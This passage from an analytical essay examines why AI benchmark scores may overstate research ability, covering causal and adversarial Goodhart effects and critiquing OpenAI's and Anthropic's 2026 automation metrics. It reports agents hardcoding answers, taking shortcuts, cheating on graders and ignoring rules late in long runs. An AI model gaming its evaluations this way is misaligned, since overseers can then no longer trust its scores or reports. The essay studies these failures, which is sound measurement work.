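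The argument for causal Goodhart is that most recent score gains come from training, which is an intervention, and that interventions often raise a score more than they advance the goal. The last step is the doubtful one, since training on research-like tasks builds some general skill. In the shadow evaluations, the agents did well at things a program can check, such as whether the code runs and the experiment finishes, but badly at things it can't easily check, such as whether a dataset is a fair test or an idea deserves more time. This pattern is suggestive because training on tasks with automatic graders would produce it. If length had been the only problem, the engineering should have suffered as well.

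This evidence is circumstantial. The length of the run did some harm, because the agents acknowledged rules early and ignored them later. Garrabrant's check would need equally strong models without such training, and there seem to be none at the frontier. Comparing a developer's own results with independent ones is a weaker check. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post on Claude Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's independent evaluations. Even so, the causal mechanism seems the best explanation of why a score below the ceiling of a well-guarded suite would overstate research ability.

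The causal problem could soon affect judgements of research quality too. Kirgis and colleagues point out that AI reviewers consistently rejected the agents' weak papers, so a reliable reviewer could provide the reward for training agents to do better research. This would reward agents for convincing the reviewer, which may differ from doing good research. The experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers can recognise a good paper, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

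People who believe that real gains outweigh all four errors can accept that the gap exists, because they claim only that ability has risen by more than the gap. In the invented example, the curve implies that researchers accepted 18% of projects from the model that scored 40%, and they accepted 24% from the model that scored 80%. The real gain of 6 points is smaller than the gap of 16, so the claim is false here. If researchers had accepted 30% from the second model, the gain would have been 12 points and the gap 10, and the claim would have been true. Testing the claim for real models requires measuring accepted research before and after training, and the laboratories' own records come closest to that.

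### Do the mechanisms take turns?

These answers might each be right at a different time. While models are weak, developers mostly pick the best of what they have, so luck dominates. Causal error dominates once they train on graded tasks, and adversarial error dominates once agents can find flaws in the grader. If this is right, moving from selection to training should widen the gap between the score and what it is meant to measure, and stronger agents should exploit the same test more often.

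Gao, Schulman and Hilton's data only partly support the first prediction. At the same measured score, reinforcement learning at first produced a larger gap between measured score and gold reward than picking the best of n answers, but it later reached a higher peak of gold reward. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. A comparison of two small models is weak evidence about current agents, but it counts against the idea that a stronger model always exploits a measure more.

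The evidence from agents on the second prediction is mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning, took far more shortcuts than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. However, Codex stopped hardcoding answers in the autoresearch experiment once the team hid the answers and scored it on unseen recordings. Strong agents also cheated little in the shadow evaluations. Capability helps an agent exploit a grader, but obvious flaws in the grader seem to matter just as much.

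The mechanisms also accumulate, so one does not simply replace another. A laboratory that trains on graded tasks still picks its best checkpoint, and an agent that finds the answer file has usually been through that training. The share of the failure that is adversarial has probably grown since 2022, when the reward-model experiments could be run without accounting for it, but it varies more between task suites than over time.

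### Counting work instead of testing it

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published such evidence, mostly records of agents' work.

OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that people can give a clearly specified research task, even one that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

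Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the first figure as more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI's figure measures how long the agents ran. If an agent took twice as long to do the same job, the ratio would rise. Anyone who treats the ratio as a measure of output is open to causal Goodhart, because a company can raise it by starting more agents, whether or not their work is any good.

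OpenAI's task success rates are more informative, although they rely on an AI classifier and cover only the tasks whose outcome it could determine. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 40% of such tasks, for example, they would finish fewer than 20% without help. People sometimes intervene when they don't need to, so the agents might finish a few more alone. But the intervention rate is little evidence that agents can be left alone with tasks that take several days.

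Success rates can also understate progress, because researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. If agents improved from 40% to 80% on easy tasks, and researchers then gave them only harder tasks at which they succeeded 40% of the time, the overall rate would be 40% again. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person, as OpenAI does, only partly corrects this, because tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty.

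High-level planning remains a minimal share of the agents' output, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities. But OpenAI measures this share in tokens, the small units of text a model produces, and deciding to abandon a project may take a single sentence. The share would stay tiny even if agents started making many such decisions.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure who leads the work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates on large chunks of the work,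 and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

The rise is large enough that Claude's role must have grown, but the share depends on what counts as a piece of work. If Claude leads one task in a hundred, and staff then give it 34 small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, it leads 35 of 134, or 26%, even though the original hundred tasks are no more automated than they were.

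The threshold between levels also makes growth look uneven. Suppose tasks' closeness to AL4 follows a bell curve. Going from 1% to 26% then takes a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations. Another shift of the same size would bring the share to about 85%, and a third to nearly 100%. Steady progress would look like a surge followed by a standstill. Near its ceiling, the index would register little further progress, as happens with a task suite.

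Even a perfectly measured share doesn't determine the pace of research. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the work would speed up by a factor of 1.35. If people also did the remaining collaborative work, roughly 64% of the total, in half the time, the factor would be about 2.4. Both results are consistent with the index, and both assume that human time is the only limit. Waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips would slow research further.

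Anthropic had made a separate judgement about pace in July. The safety document for Claude Opus 5 put the model's AI research abilities at about the level of Claude Mythos 5. It concluded that the model was "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers and did not cross Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. The index's 26% for August is compatible with that, because Claude can lead many supervised tasks without replacing the people who choose and check them. OpenAI also cautions that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with its metrics. Both companies therefore draw more modest conclusions about pace than their headline figures on work might suggest.

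Both sets of figures also have an adversarial weakness. The companies choose what to count and when to publish, and both want to show investors progress while persuading governments that they have it under control. Anthropic used its own models to make the index's ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there are no standard methods yet and that AI systems would be evaluating AI-generated work. The rating could rise simply because a newer Claude describes its contribution more confidently or writes clearer records of it.

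Outsiders may soon be able to check Claude's ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. The evaluators could draw a random sample of tasks from February and August and have people rate each one without seeing Claude's rating. If Claude's ratings exceeded the human ratings by a wider margin in August than in February, part of the rise from under 1% to 26% would come from a change in the rater.
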